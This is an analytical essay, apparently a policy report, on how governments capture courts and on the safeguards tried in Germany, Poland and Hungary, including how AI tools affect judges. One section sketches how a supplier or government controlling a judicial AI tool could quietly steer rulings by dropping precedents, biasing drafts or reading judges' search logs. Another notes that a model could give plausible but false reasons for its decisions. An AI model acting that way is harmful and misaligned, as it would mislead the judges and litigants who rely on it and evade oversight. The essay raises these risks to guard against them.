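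Other theories predict different effects. Popova found that insecure rulers put more pressure on judges, so a ruler whom AI made more secure might leave them alone. Ginsburg and Moustafa expect secure autocrats to value courts partly because lawsuits reveal misconduct by officials. An autocrat whose software reads officials' messages would need those lawsuits less, though he might still want courts to reassure investors. The insurance argument therefore applies best to an elected ruler who tolerates judges mainly because she fears her successor.

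### Observed: how judges respond to an algorithm's advice

Judges have used risk scores for decades, mostly to decide whom to release before trial and what sentences to give. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that these scores have had modest effects at most.

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 cases, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor formula that estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers gave the assessment to the court in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. When the court had the assessment, its decision matched the recommendation 70% of the time. Many of those decisions would have been the same without it, so this figure does not measure its influence. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in either kind of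 mistake, releasing people who went on to reoffend or being too strict with people who would not have.

| Evidence | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin trial | Risk assessment in randomly chosen cases, 1,891 in all | No significant change in errors |
| Review of 22 studies | Comparisons without random assignment | Odds of incarceration 37% lower, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias |
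| Laboratory experiment | Volunteers predicted reoffending, then saw an algorithm's advice | Participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases |
| Pakistan trial | 1,559 judges randomly assigned to three groups | 6.3% more cases resolved with AI and suitable training |

If the result from the 22 studies were reliable, it would mean a substantial drop in incarceration, for example from a rate of 50% to about 39%. The Wisconsin trial is better evidence, though it tested only one tool in one place.

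Judges often override algorithmic advice. In Virginia, a sentencing score lost influence over time, which suggests that judges were not becoming dependent on it. Some overrides looked worse than the advice, since departures from the score tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. But a study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of details it did not have.

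These results may understate the effect of giving judges a score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm as she sees its advice in more of her cases. An experiment that gives her a score in only half of them could therefore miss part of the effect. The model does not measure how large this error might be.

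Language models are a bigger change because they can find the law and draft the judgment. *Courts of Tomorrow*, by Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, describes the first large field experiment, which the researchers ran with Pakistan's judiciary. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT for trial judges in 118 courts. One group received the assistant and training in using it, another received AI with general training on law and technology, and a third received only the general training. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that combining the tool with appropriate training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

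A judge who used to finish 100 cases would now finish about 106, which is useful in a country with 2.26 million pending cases. But a tool that speeds judges up could also bias their rulings slightly towards one kind of litigant, and a general measure of quality might not detect that bias.

Judges can also sign AI drafts without checking them properly. Two American federal judges withdrew inaccurate orders that their staff had drafted with generative AI, according to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* (2026). Pakistan's Supreme Court has approved AI for research and drafting but warned judges about automation bias and losing their autonomy, Daily Times reports.

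### Observed: Chinese courts supervise judges with software

American judges can usually ignore a risk score without harming their careers, but Chinese judges may have to explain decisions that differ from the software's output.

China's Supreme People's Court has promoted "smart courts" for about a decade. Their software transcribes hearings, assigns cases and finds similar past judgments. Some systems also compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings and issue a warning if it differs too much. In some courts, the warning also goes to the judge's superiors. Suppose courts usually punish a certain kind of theft with 10 to 14 months in prison, and a judge proposes four months. The system flags her draft, and a senior judge can ask her to justify it.

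In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance that endorsed these warnings as a way to manage judges. It also barred AI from deciding cases in a judge's place, limited the use of its output to reference and kept judges responsible for their rulings. But judges may still have good reason to follow the AI's advice. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that they had to consult the system in every case and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation.

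Software that flags unusual rulings can help identify unfair differences in sentencing for the same crime, as well as judges who took bribes or gave in to local officials. But it detects only that a ruling is unusual, so it would flag a judge who acquitted a defendant because the police had forced a confession just as it would flag one who was bribed to acquit.

These courts already worked under the Communist Party's leadership, so the software did not capture them, but it made them easier to supervise. A court president who once had time to read a small share of drafts can now have software check all of them and read only the ones it flags. The official documents show that the systems exist and what they are for, but not how often a warning changes a ruling or whether officials have used warnings to influence political cases.

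The Wisconsin result is a poor guide to how AI could affect judges elsewhere, because the Wisconsin court was free to disregard the score. In Turkey, where a council decides judges' postings and promotions, the same score could have much more influence if the council could see which judges had ignored it.

### Possible: one supplier could influence many judges

To capture a court by ordinary means, a government has to replace, threaten or promote individual judges. If the judges all used the same AI tool, whoever controlled it could influence all of them at once.

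The simplest way to capture a court through AI would be to change what judges find in their research. JudgeGPT searches a database of about 129,000 documents, nearly all of them judicial opinions. If someone removed a line of precedents on unlawful detention, judges who relied on the tool might never learn that it existed. Someone with access to the model's instructions could make its drafts slightly more favourable to the government. A log of searches would also help someone trying to influence a court, because it could show which judge had been reading about limits on presidential power the week before a ruling.

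A small change to an AI tool that judges use for drafting could alter many rulings without attracting attention. If 1,500 judges each used the tool to draft 200 judgments a year, and an altered setting changed the outcome in 1% of them, 3,000 rulings a year would change, but only two per judge on average. Appeals would correct some of them, unless the appeal judges used the same tool.

Courts depend on outside suppliers for AI tools. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The Chinese company iFlytek helped build Shanghai's system for criminal cases. Just Security argues that private suppliers bring profit motives and secrecy into public functions, and cites COMPAS as an example. A supplier can also raise its prices, change its model or end the service, which would matter more once a court had reorganised its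 work around the tool.

The government may control the software that courts use. Since 2018 Poland's justice ministry has run the program that randomly assigns cases to judges, and it disclosed the algorithm only after campaigners won in court. A minister who could influence that program could send a sensitive case to a judge who already agreed with him, without needing to influence any judge.

No public evidence shows that a supplier or a government has secretly used such a tool to steer judges, in Poland or elsewhere. This is only moderately reassuring, because to detect steering, an outsider would need to know when the tool changed and compare thousands of rulings from before and after. The supplier or the government may hold the records of both the changes and the rulings.

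Judges' willingness to override risk scores offers some protection. If they do so as often as the American studies suggest, a supplier would gain little by adjusting a score. Research and drafting tools are a greater concern, because they could leave out a relevant precedent without the judge noticing.

### What AI could do for claimants and courts

AI could also make courts harder to ignore by helping people prove that an authority is acting unlawfully. To challenge the council's whole policy, Ruth's lawyers would need evidence of many unlawful refusals. If the council disclosed 5,000 refusal letters, reading them at 10 minutes each would take one person more than 800 hours. A language model could pick out the letters to applicants whose illnesses fluctuate, and the lawyers could check those and a sample of the rest.

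Researchers have already found patterns in legal decisions that can't be seen in any single file. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, researchers used machine learning to analyse bail decisions and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Lawyers could apply the same method to an agency's decisions on benefits or visas. Governments could also apply it to judges, and some judges dislike being analysed this way, whoever does it. In 2019 France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they rule.

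Some evidence suggests that AI makes legal work cheaper. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 127 American law students completed six legal tasks, with and without AI. The AI tools raised productivity considerably on most tasks, although one of them also increased the number of invented sources. If lawyers can prepare a case in half the time, more people can afford to bring one. But the trial measured how well students worked, and no comparable trial has shown that AI helps more people win against a government.

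Authorities can use the same tools to defend themselves. A ministry that faces thousands of claims can spread the cost of a good system across all of them, which is the advantage Galanter attributed to repeat players. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to prevent the government from having more and better AI tools than individuals do. They also see a trade-off, because measures to stop people misusing dangerous AI systems could concentrate power in the government.

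AI could also overwhelm the courts by making claims cheaper to bring. Suppose a court receives 100 cases a month and resolves all of them. If AI increased new claims by a fifth and judges resolved 6.3% more cases, as they did in Pakistan, the backlog would grow by about 14 cases a month. A government that wanted to delay a ruling would benefit from that backlog.

Judges may gain most from AI in disputes where they now defer because they lack expertise, as the D.C. Circuit did on the risks of Claude. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer if AI gives them expertise comparable to the executive's. In a case like Anthropic's, AI could help a judge search the government's record for evidence that contradicts its claims. The judge would still need access to secret material and a tool that neither the government nor the company controlled.

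## Which safeguards protect courts from capture, and how have they held?

An AI tool that helps a judge question the government's claims is of little use if the government can replace the judge. Constitutions contain many rules meant to prevent this, but few make capture impossible. Landau and Dixon call even a good design a "speed bump", because almost any movement can take over a court given enough time in power. Delay still helps, since the movement may lose an election before it captures the court.

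### Appointments, terms and the size of the court

Landau and Dixon worry most about court packing, because a government that wants judges to attack democracy for it needs a court that is both powerful and loyal. Their first remedy is to divide the power to appoint judges. Dividing it between a president and a legislature may achieve little, since one party can win both, so they would give part of it to institutions outside party politics. In Colombia, the president, the highest administrative court and the Supreme Court each propose candidates for a third of the seats on the Constitutional Court, and the Senate chooses from their lists. That court blocked President Uribe's third term after he had governed for almost eight years, which is encouraging but only one case. However, senior judges who propose candidates can favour those who think like them.

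Some countries require a supermajority to appoint judges, which normally forces a government to agree on them with its opponents. Hungary requires two-thirds of parliament to elect a constitutional judge, but its electoral system gives the winning party a large bonus. With 54% of the vote, Fidesz won about 68% of the seats in 2022, and its opponents won 70% in 2026 (Sadurski 2026, *Special Feature*). In both parliaments the winner could choose judges alone. Where no party is that strong, the requirement can lead to deadlock over appointments.

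Long single terms remove a judge's reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. Landau and Dixon also want the terms to end at different times. Suppose nine judges serve nine-year terms and one retires each year. A new government needs five years to appoint a majority, so it usually has to win a second election first. But if an ordinary law can add ten seats, the government can appoint ten of 19 judges in its first week.

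Landau and Dixon would put a court's size, appointment rules and removal rules in the constitution, so that an ordinary law can't change them. Venezuela enlarged its Supreme Court by ordinary law, and Poland's government also used ordinary laws to weaken its Constitutional Tribunal. Where one party can amend the constitution alone, as in Hungary, Landau and Dixon suggest making these particular provisions harder to change, for example by requiring a referendum.

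They worry less about a court's budget and powers, because a weakened court may do less damage than a strong one that has been captured. They even suggest that some fragile democracies might choose a weaker court from the start. Hungary is a reason for caution about this view, because Fidesz cut the Constitutional Court's powers over tax and budget laws while it was still packing the court.

### Germany's 2024 amendment

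Germany strengthened the protections for its Federal Constitutional Court before anyone attacked it. The constitution, called the Basic Law, used to leave the number of judges and the length of their terms to ordinary legislation, which a simple majority could change. Politicians from the main parties had watched events in Poland and Hungary, and the far-right AfD was gaining support at home. In December 2024 the Bundestag, the lower house, voted 600 to 69 to put the main rules in the Basic Law. The court has 16 judges in two panels of eight, and each judge serves a single term of 12 years, or until age 68 if that comes sooner. Changing these rules now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

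The amendment also addresses deadlock. The Bundestag elects half the judges and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, elects the other half. If one house fails to fill a seat in time, the law can let the other do so.

The amendment left out the rule that judges need a two-thirds vote to be elected. That rule remains in ordinary law, so a simple majority could abolish it and then fill each vacancy alone. But putting it in the constitution would have given any party with a third of the seats a permanent veto.

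That cost became clear in Germany in July 2025, when the governing coalition called off the election of three judges because conservative members rejected one candidate, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. The conservatives, Social Democrats and Greens together held 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds. Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew, and the Bundestag filled the three seats in September. No German government has tried to capture the court since the amendment, so its main protections remain untested.

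### Poland's judicial council

A judicial council decides judges' appointments, promotions or discipline in place of ministers. It is meant to stop a government from controlling judges through their careers, but it also gives a government one small body to capture instead of thousands of judges.

Poland's constitution reserves 15 of the 25 seats on its National Council of the Judiciary for judges but doesn't say who elects them. Judges had always done so until December 2017, when the PiS majority passed a law that gave the choice to the lower house of parliament and ended the existing members' terms early. Politicians then held or had filled 23 of the 25 seats, all except those of the presidents of the two highest courts.

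The new council recommended more than 2,000 judges for appointment or promotion. The European association of judicial councils suspended it in 2018 and expelled it in 2021. In 2024 parliament passed a bill to let judges elect the 15 members again, but President Duda sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it.

A clearer sentence in the constitution would have made this capture harder. But giving judges full control also has a drawback. In Chile, the Supreme Court held back lower-court judges who departed from its conservative views.

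### Who hears the case

Random assignment stops a government or litigant from steering a case to a friendly judge. It ended the arrangement in Waco, Texas, that had let patent owners count on getting a particular judge. Germany instead has the judges of each court decide in advance how to divide the coming year's cases. Both methods make it harder to give a case to the judge who knows the subject best.

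Random assignment protects litigants only if the people running it are trustworthy and the pool of judges is fair. Poland's justice ministry operates the software that assigns cases, so the protection there depends on the ministry. In Turkey, the council had picked a few judges to handle detentions, so choosing among them at random would have changed little.

Appeals courts often hear cases in small panels, which can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose four of a court's 11 judges hold a view of executive power that the other seven reject. A random panel of three will have a majority from the group of four about 28% of the time. A rehearing by the full court lets the seven correct the result. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) identifies three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed its panels' rulings for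 the executive, and expects it to rehear Anthropic's case. Three successes are little evidence of how often such requests fail. Rehearing also adds months to a case, and it doesn't help once a government has captured the full court.

### What European courts achieved in Poland

A government has a harder time packing a court outside its own country, but what such courts could protect depended heavily on how quickly they acted. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change that October, months before its final judgment, and by the end of the year parliament had let the judges return. By the time the same court ruled against Hungary's early retirement of judges in 2012, the government had already filled many of the posts.

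Poland resisted longer over a new Disciplinary Chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. The Court of Justice ruled against the chamber in July 2021 and later imposed a penalty of €1 million a day, which it halved in 2023. The total passed €500 million, which the European Commission deducted from EU payments to Poland. Parliament replaced the chamber in 2022. But *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists* (Harper, 2026) reports that many judges on the new chamber also got their posts through the captured council, including the chamber's president, whom Poland's head of state chose in July 2026.

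The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe rather than the EU, ruled in 2021 that a panel of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal that included an improperly elected judge was not a "tribunal established by law". The Tribunal answered that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply to it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Tribunal was not independent and impartial. But neither European court can dismiss a Polish judge or appoint a replacement.

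International courts can also compensate a removed judge without restoring the job. Hungary removed András Baka as president of its Supreme Court after he criticised the government's judicial reforms. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2016 and received compensation, but his successor kept the post. Governments can also leave these systems, as Venezuela did when it withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in 2013.

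Landau and Dixon want foreign governments and international bodies to stop presuming that every constitutional court deserves respect. When a ruling clearly damages democracy and its reasoning or procedure is suspicious, outsiders should criticise it as they would criticise a politician for doing the same. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded more mildly with a report on presidential term limits that found no human right to re-election, undercutting the argument Bolivia's court had used. Sanctions on judges are a stronger response, but they can help a ruler who wants to blame foreign interference.

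### Poland: repair without enough votes

Rules that protect judges also protect loyalists on a captured court. A new government can obey such a court, which leaves its opponents in control of the court, or it can ignore or replace the court, as the captors did. Landau and Dixon recognise this problem and accept that packing a court can help democracy if would-be authoritarians had already captured it.

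Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 without enough votes to override a presidential veto. In March 2024 it stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings because it considered the Tribunal no longer a lawful court. PiS had also refused to publish rulings it disliked. European judgments supported Tusk's position but not that of PiS, though both governments decided for themselves which rulings were valid.

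The coalition could also wait for judges' terms to end. Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) explains that by early 2026 nine judges remained, all elected under PiS, and that the Tribunal needs 11 of its 15 members for a full bench. Parliament elected six more in March. President Karol Nawrocki, backed by PiS, accepted the oaths of two, just enough for a full bench. His office said it still had doubts about how parliament had elected the other four, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov't bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). The four took their oaths in parliament instead, and the Tribunal's president refused to let them hear cases.

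In October a fifth judge, Maciej Berek, also took the oath in the Sejm without President Karol Nawrocki. The Venice Commission says the president must urgently accept the oaths, and that if he refuses, judges may swear them without him as long as they address the oath to him (UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*). Nawrocki says judges can take office only by swearing the oath in front of him. Justice minister Waldemar Żurek replies that the president appoints ordinary judges but only receives the oaths of Tribunal judges, whom parliament elects (Wprost's *Przytyk Nawrockiego wobec sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*).

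Żurek has the better argument, because a president who could accept two judges and reject four would in effect be choosing the court. Duda used the same power against the previous parliament's judges in 2015. But the coalition weakened its claim to be restoring neutrality by electing Berek, a former minister in Tusk's cabinet. A constitution could prevent such disputes by letting an elected judge start work after a fixed number of days if the president does nothing.

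The judges recommended by the captured council are a larger problem. Voiding all their appointments could reopen huge numbers of ordinary divorces, debts and convictions, while keeping them all would reward the capture. Reviewing judges individually is fairer but slow. President Nawrocki has made cooperation harder by refusing to promote judges who question their colleagues' status. Mediafax's *Președintele Poloniei, Karol Nawrocki, oprește numirea a zeci de judecători* reports that he rejected 46 nominations in November 2025.

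### Hungary: repair with too much power

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in April 2026, so the new government can amend the constitution alone, as Fidesz could. Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up*, contrasts Hungary, where any part of the constitution can be amended, with Germany, where the Basic Law protects some principles from amendment by any majority.

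In July Tisza passed the 17th Amendment, which removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15 on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt. A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, had to leave because he had sat in parliament for about 20 years. A new rule limits service there to 12 years, and taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* explains that anyone over the limit can no longer be a constitutional judge either.

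Other parts of the amendment reduce the government's power. The Constitutional Court can again fully review tax and budget laws, which a government that only wanted a loyal court would have little reason to allow. The court's judges can again elect their own president. New judges serve nine years instead of 12 and cannot be reappointed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*.

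Critics object mainly to how the government removed people and how it is choosing their successors. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) points out that the government chose not to use the constitution's existing procedure for impeaching the president. The Constitutional Court would have conducted the impeachment, so the government had an obvious reason to avoid it. That does not excuse the short public consultation. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) notes that the public had five days to comment on the draft amendment, when Hungarian law requires at least eight for ordinary legislation.

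Parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to Hende's seat with 138 votes, days after Tisza announced his name. Amnesty International said that one party had chosen the judge without consulting others, as under Viktor Orbán (ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*). The procedure could just as easily have put a loyalist on the court, even if Sonnevend proves to be an excellent judge.

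Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, argue that the amendment removed too few judges, and for the wrong reason. They would have ended the term of every judge whom one party had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement. They would also have given today's opposition a real role in choosing the replacements, while preventing it from delaying the process indefinitely. This is more drastic than an age limit but easier to defend, because it removes judges over a fault in their appointment rather than their age.

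Fazekas and colleagues also criticize a new procedure for removing the heads of the Supreme Court and the court administration. Judges can start the process, but details were still missing in August, and Fazekas and colleagues expected removal to require the support of two-thirds of voting judges. Under that rule, the Supreme Court's president would remain in charge of the judiciary even if 60% voted to remove him.

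In August the Constitutional Court refused to review the content of the amendment. The majority relied on limits that Fidesz had introduced in 2013 to protect its own amendments. Dissenting judges, including Polt, argued for wider review and drew on a 2012 ruling that had gone against Fidesz. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) describes how doctrines developed for or against Fidesz were now being used by the opposite side. Limits on judicial review that a party introduces to protect itself can later protect its successors too.

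*Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the dismissals "perilous but necessary". The strongest argument that they were necessary is that loyal judges could have blocked reforms for years after voters rejected the party that chose them. The danger is that the next party with two-thirds of parliament can cite Magyar as a precedent. He could reduce that danger by requiring cross-party agreement on judges in the new constitution he has promised, even when one party has enough seats to act alone. The Venice Commission plans to adopt its opinion on Sulyok's removal and the new constitution at its session on 11 and 12 December (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

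### Safeguards for cases about AI

Judges who are free to rule against a government still need timely evidence about its software. Most of the safeguards that would help already exist in some form, but few are specific to AI.

| Safeguard | What exists in law | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs and model versions | Parties to a lawsuit must usually keep evidence; the EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems | A general duty to keep a working copy of each old model |
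| Confidential disclosure to judges | Courts in Europe and the United States can examine secrets privately | A reliable way for claimants to answer evidence they cannot see |
| Court-appointed experts | Available in many countries, but rare in American trials | A permanent group of AI experts for courts |
| Standing for organisations | Broad in the Netherlands and South Africa; EU law lets approved groups sue companies for consumers | Comparable access in US federal courts |
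| Expedited review | Judges can speed up urgent cases and issue temporary orders | An automatic fast track for harmful AI systems |
| Courts' control of their own software | US federal courts run their own filing system | The same independence where a ministry runs the software |

The AI Act's logging duties have not yet taken effect. They will require logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short. Ruth could wait months before learning that a model had scored her, and the dispute between CK and Dun & Bradstreet lasted for years. Ruth would also need the version of the model that scored her, because a log records what the model did but doesn't let an expert run it again.

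Keeping everything creates other risks. In 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing over copyright might need them. The order covered the conversations of many people with no connection to the lawsuit and ended after several months. For decisions like Ruth's, an authority could keep the model and the applicant's data under seal until the appeal deadline had passed.

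Confidential disclosure weakens the excuse that a vendor's secrets prevent any review, but it is unfair to the person who cannot see the evidence. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant in closed hearings but generally cannot discuss the secret material with her. A mistake that only she would recognise may therefore go uncorrected. This risk makes confidential disclosure easier to justify for source code than for facts about a person.

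An independent expert can help a court with the source code. In 1996 an American judge appointed four scientists to assess claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, and they reported that the evidence did not support a link. The panel gave judges across the country a neutral account, but it took two years and someone had to choose its members. Dutch administrative courts use a permanent foundation of experts for environmental and planning disputes. A similar body for AI would be quicker than finding new experts for each case, but it would be independent only if neither the government nor AI companies controlled its appointments and funding.

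Wider standing and faster hearings also have drawbacks. Campaign groups may choose cases that suit their aims more than the needs of the people affected, and a rushed judge may decide on poor evidence. A temporary order reduces that last risk by protecting people while the evidence comes in. Courts that run their own software do not depend on a ministry for it, but this does not make it secure, and they need money and staff to protect it. The American federal courts' filing system suffered a serious breach that became public in 2025.

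Administrative law can also help judges who know less than the body they review. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, observes that courts can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even if they cannot tell whether its decision was best. He suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help govern AI. He also hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. Until then, a model could satisfy a rule that only requires it to state reasons by giving plausible but false ones.

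### Law-following AI

These safeguards help a judge reach a sound ruling, but someone must still carry it out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. The requirement would apply in government and other high-stakes settings and cover core rules such as those in constitutional and criminal law. The AI systems themselves would have legal duties, somewhat as companies already do.

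Earlier schemes would have required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think such translation is no longer necessary, because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal text. Some developers already train models to refuse certain illegal requests, but a general legal duty to refuse such requests is only a proposal. If such a duty worked, software managing a prison's records would refuse a minister's instruction to hide a release order from the governor.

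Someone would have to decide what the law requires when courts disagree. A system could obey both rulings on Anthropic, since they cover different measures. Poland is a harder case because its president and government dispute who may sit on the Constitutional Tribunal, and the EU's Court of Justice does not consider the Tribunal independent. An AI agent working for a Polish ministry could follow any of these positions.

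| Rule for the agent | What it would do with a disputed Tribunal ruling | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the highest national court | Carry out the ruling | Whoever captures the court also directs the software |
| Obey the government's lawyers | Ignore the ruling | The government decides which judgments bind it |
| Use the developer's view of the law | Depends on the company | A private company decides which courts count |
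| Stop and ask a human | Wait for an official | The official may work for the person giving the unlawful order |

The first rule is the natural choice in a country with independent courts, but it makes those courts more valuable to capture. In Venezuela after 2016, software that obeyed the Supreme Court would have treated the opposition legislature's laws as void. Human officials mostly complied too, but at least some could have objected, as the attorney general did in 2017, whereas identical AI agents would probably all comply.

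A narrower rule might avoid the worst outcomes. If the validity of an order was in serious dispute, the agent would continue routine work but refuse actions that are severe and hard to undo, such as deleting voter records. It would also preserve the evidence and inform several independent institutions. Someone would still have to define what counts as a serious dispute, and a government could drop suppliers whose models refuse its orders. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" could help the Pentagon do so.

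### Does protecting courts mean rule by judges?

Many of these safeguards make judges harder for voters to influence. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to giving courts the last word over legislation. He imagines a society with a well-functioning elected legislature, independent courts and a general commitment to rights, in which people disagree sincerely about what those rights require. Judges disagree about this too, and settle it by majority vote. Waldron asks why a five-to-four court vote should override the votes of representatives elected by millions of people.

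Waldron's argument concerns courts that strike down legislation, so it does not apply to most challenges to automated decisions, which are about whether officials obeyed the legislation. A judge who annuls Ruth's refusal because Parliament gave the decision to an officer is enforcing what the legislature chose. In SyRI, however, the court in The Hague refused to apply legislation that authorised the system. Waldron's objection has force there, though the ruling left parliament free to write a law with better safeguards.

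His assumptions also exclude the countries where capture is most likely. If a ruling party has rigged the elections, the legislature cannot claim to speak for equal citizens. But judges are also most likely to lose their independence in unreliable democracies, where stronger judicial powers could help the ruler, so neither trusting nor distrusting courts works as a general rule.

A country can hold judges accountable for their conduct without making them fear punishment for their rulings. It can require them to publish reasons and disclose financial interests, remove them for proven misconduct, and appoint them for a single fixed term so that every seat eventually changes hands. Legislators can respond to an unpopular ruling by changing the law. In Canada, they can also keep a law in force for renewable five-year periods despite most of the rights in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This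 power gives an angry majority an alternative to packing the court, but it harms minorities when a legislature overrides their rights. Quebec, for example, used it to protect a ban on religious symbols for many public employees.

The case for insulating courts from politics is strongest for appointments, removals and individual judgments, because interference there can decide cases in the government's favour without a change in the law. Voters have a better claim to influence what the law says. Politicians can reasonably tell courts how much to defer on AI policy, as long as they cannot choose which judge applies that instruction to their own conduct.

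### How the safeguards performed against each method

| Method of capture | Safeguard | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adding seats | Fixed size in the constitution | Germany's is untested; in Hungary one party could amend the constitution alone |
| Filling vacancies with loyalists | Several appointing bodies, supermajorities and staggered terms | Colombia's court still blocked a popular president; Hungary's supermajority rule failed |
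| Refusing to seat elected judges | Automatic entry into office after a deadline | Only a suggestion; Poland had such disputes in 2015 and 2026 |
| Forcing judges to retire early | Protected terms and rapid orders from an outside court | An early order worked in Poland in 2018; a later ruling achieved less in Hungary |
| Controlling judges' careers | Judicial council | Captured in Poland; politicians choose the members in Turkey |
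| Choosing who hears a case | Random or fixed assignment | Ended one judge's hold on patent cases in Texas; a ministry runs the system in Poland |
| Cutting a court's powers | Powers set out in the constitution | Fidesz amended them; Tisza restored them |
| Punishing individual judges | Outside court | Baka won compensation but did not get his job back |
| Ignoring judgments | Fines and law-following AI | Fines on Poland brought partial compliance; law-following AI is a proposal |
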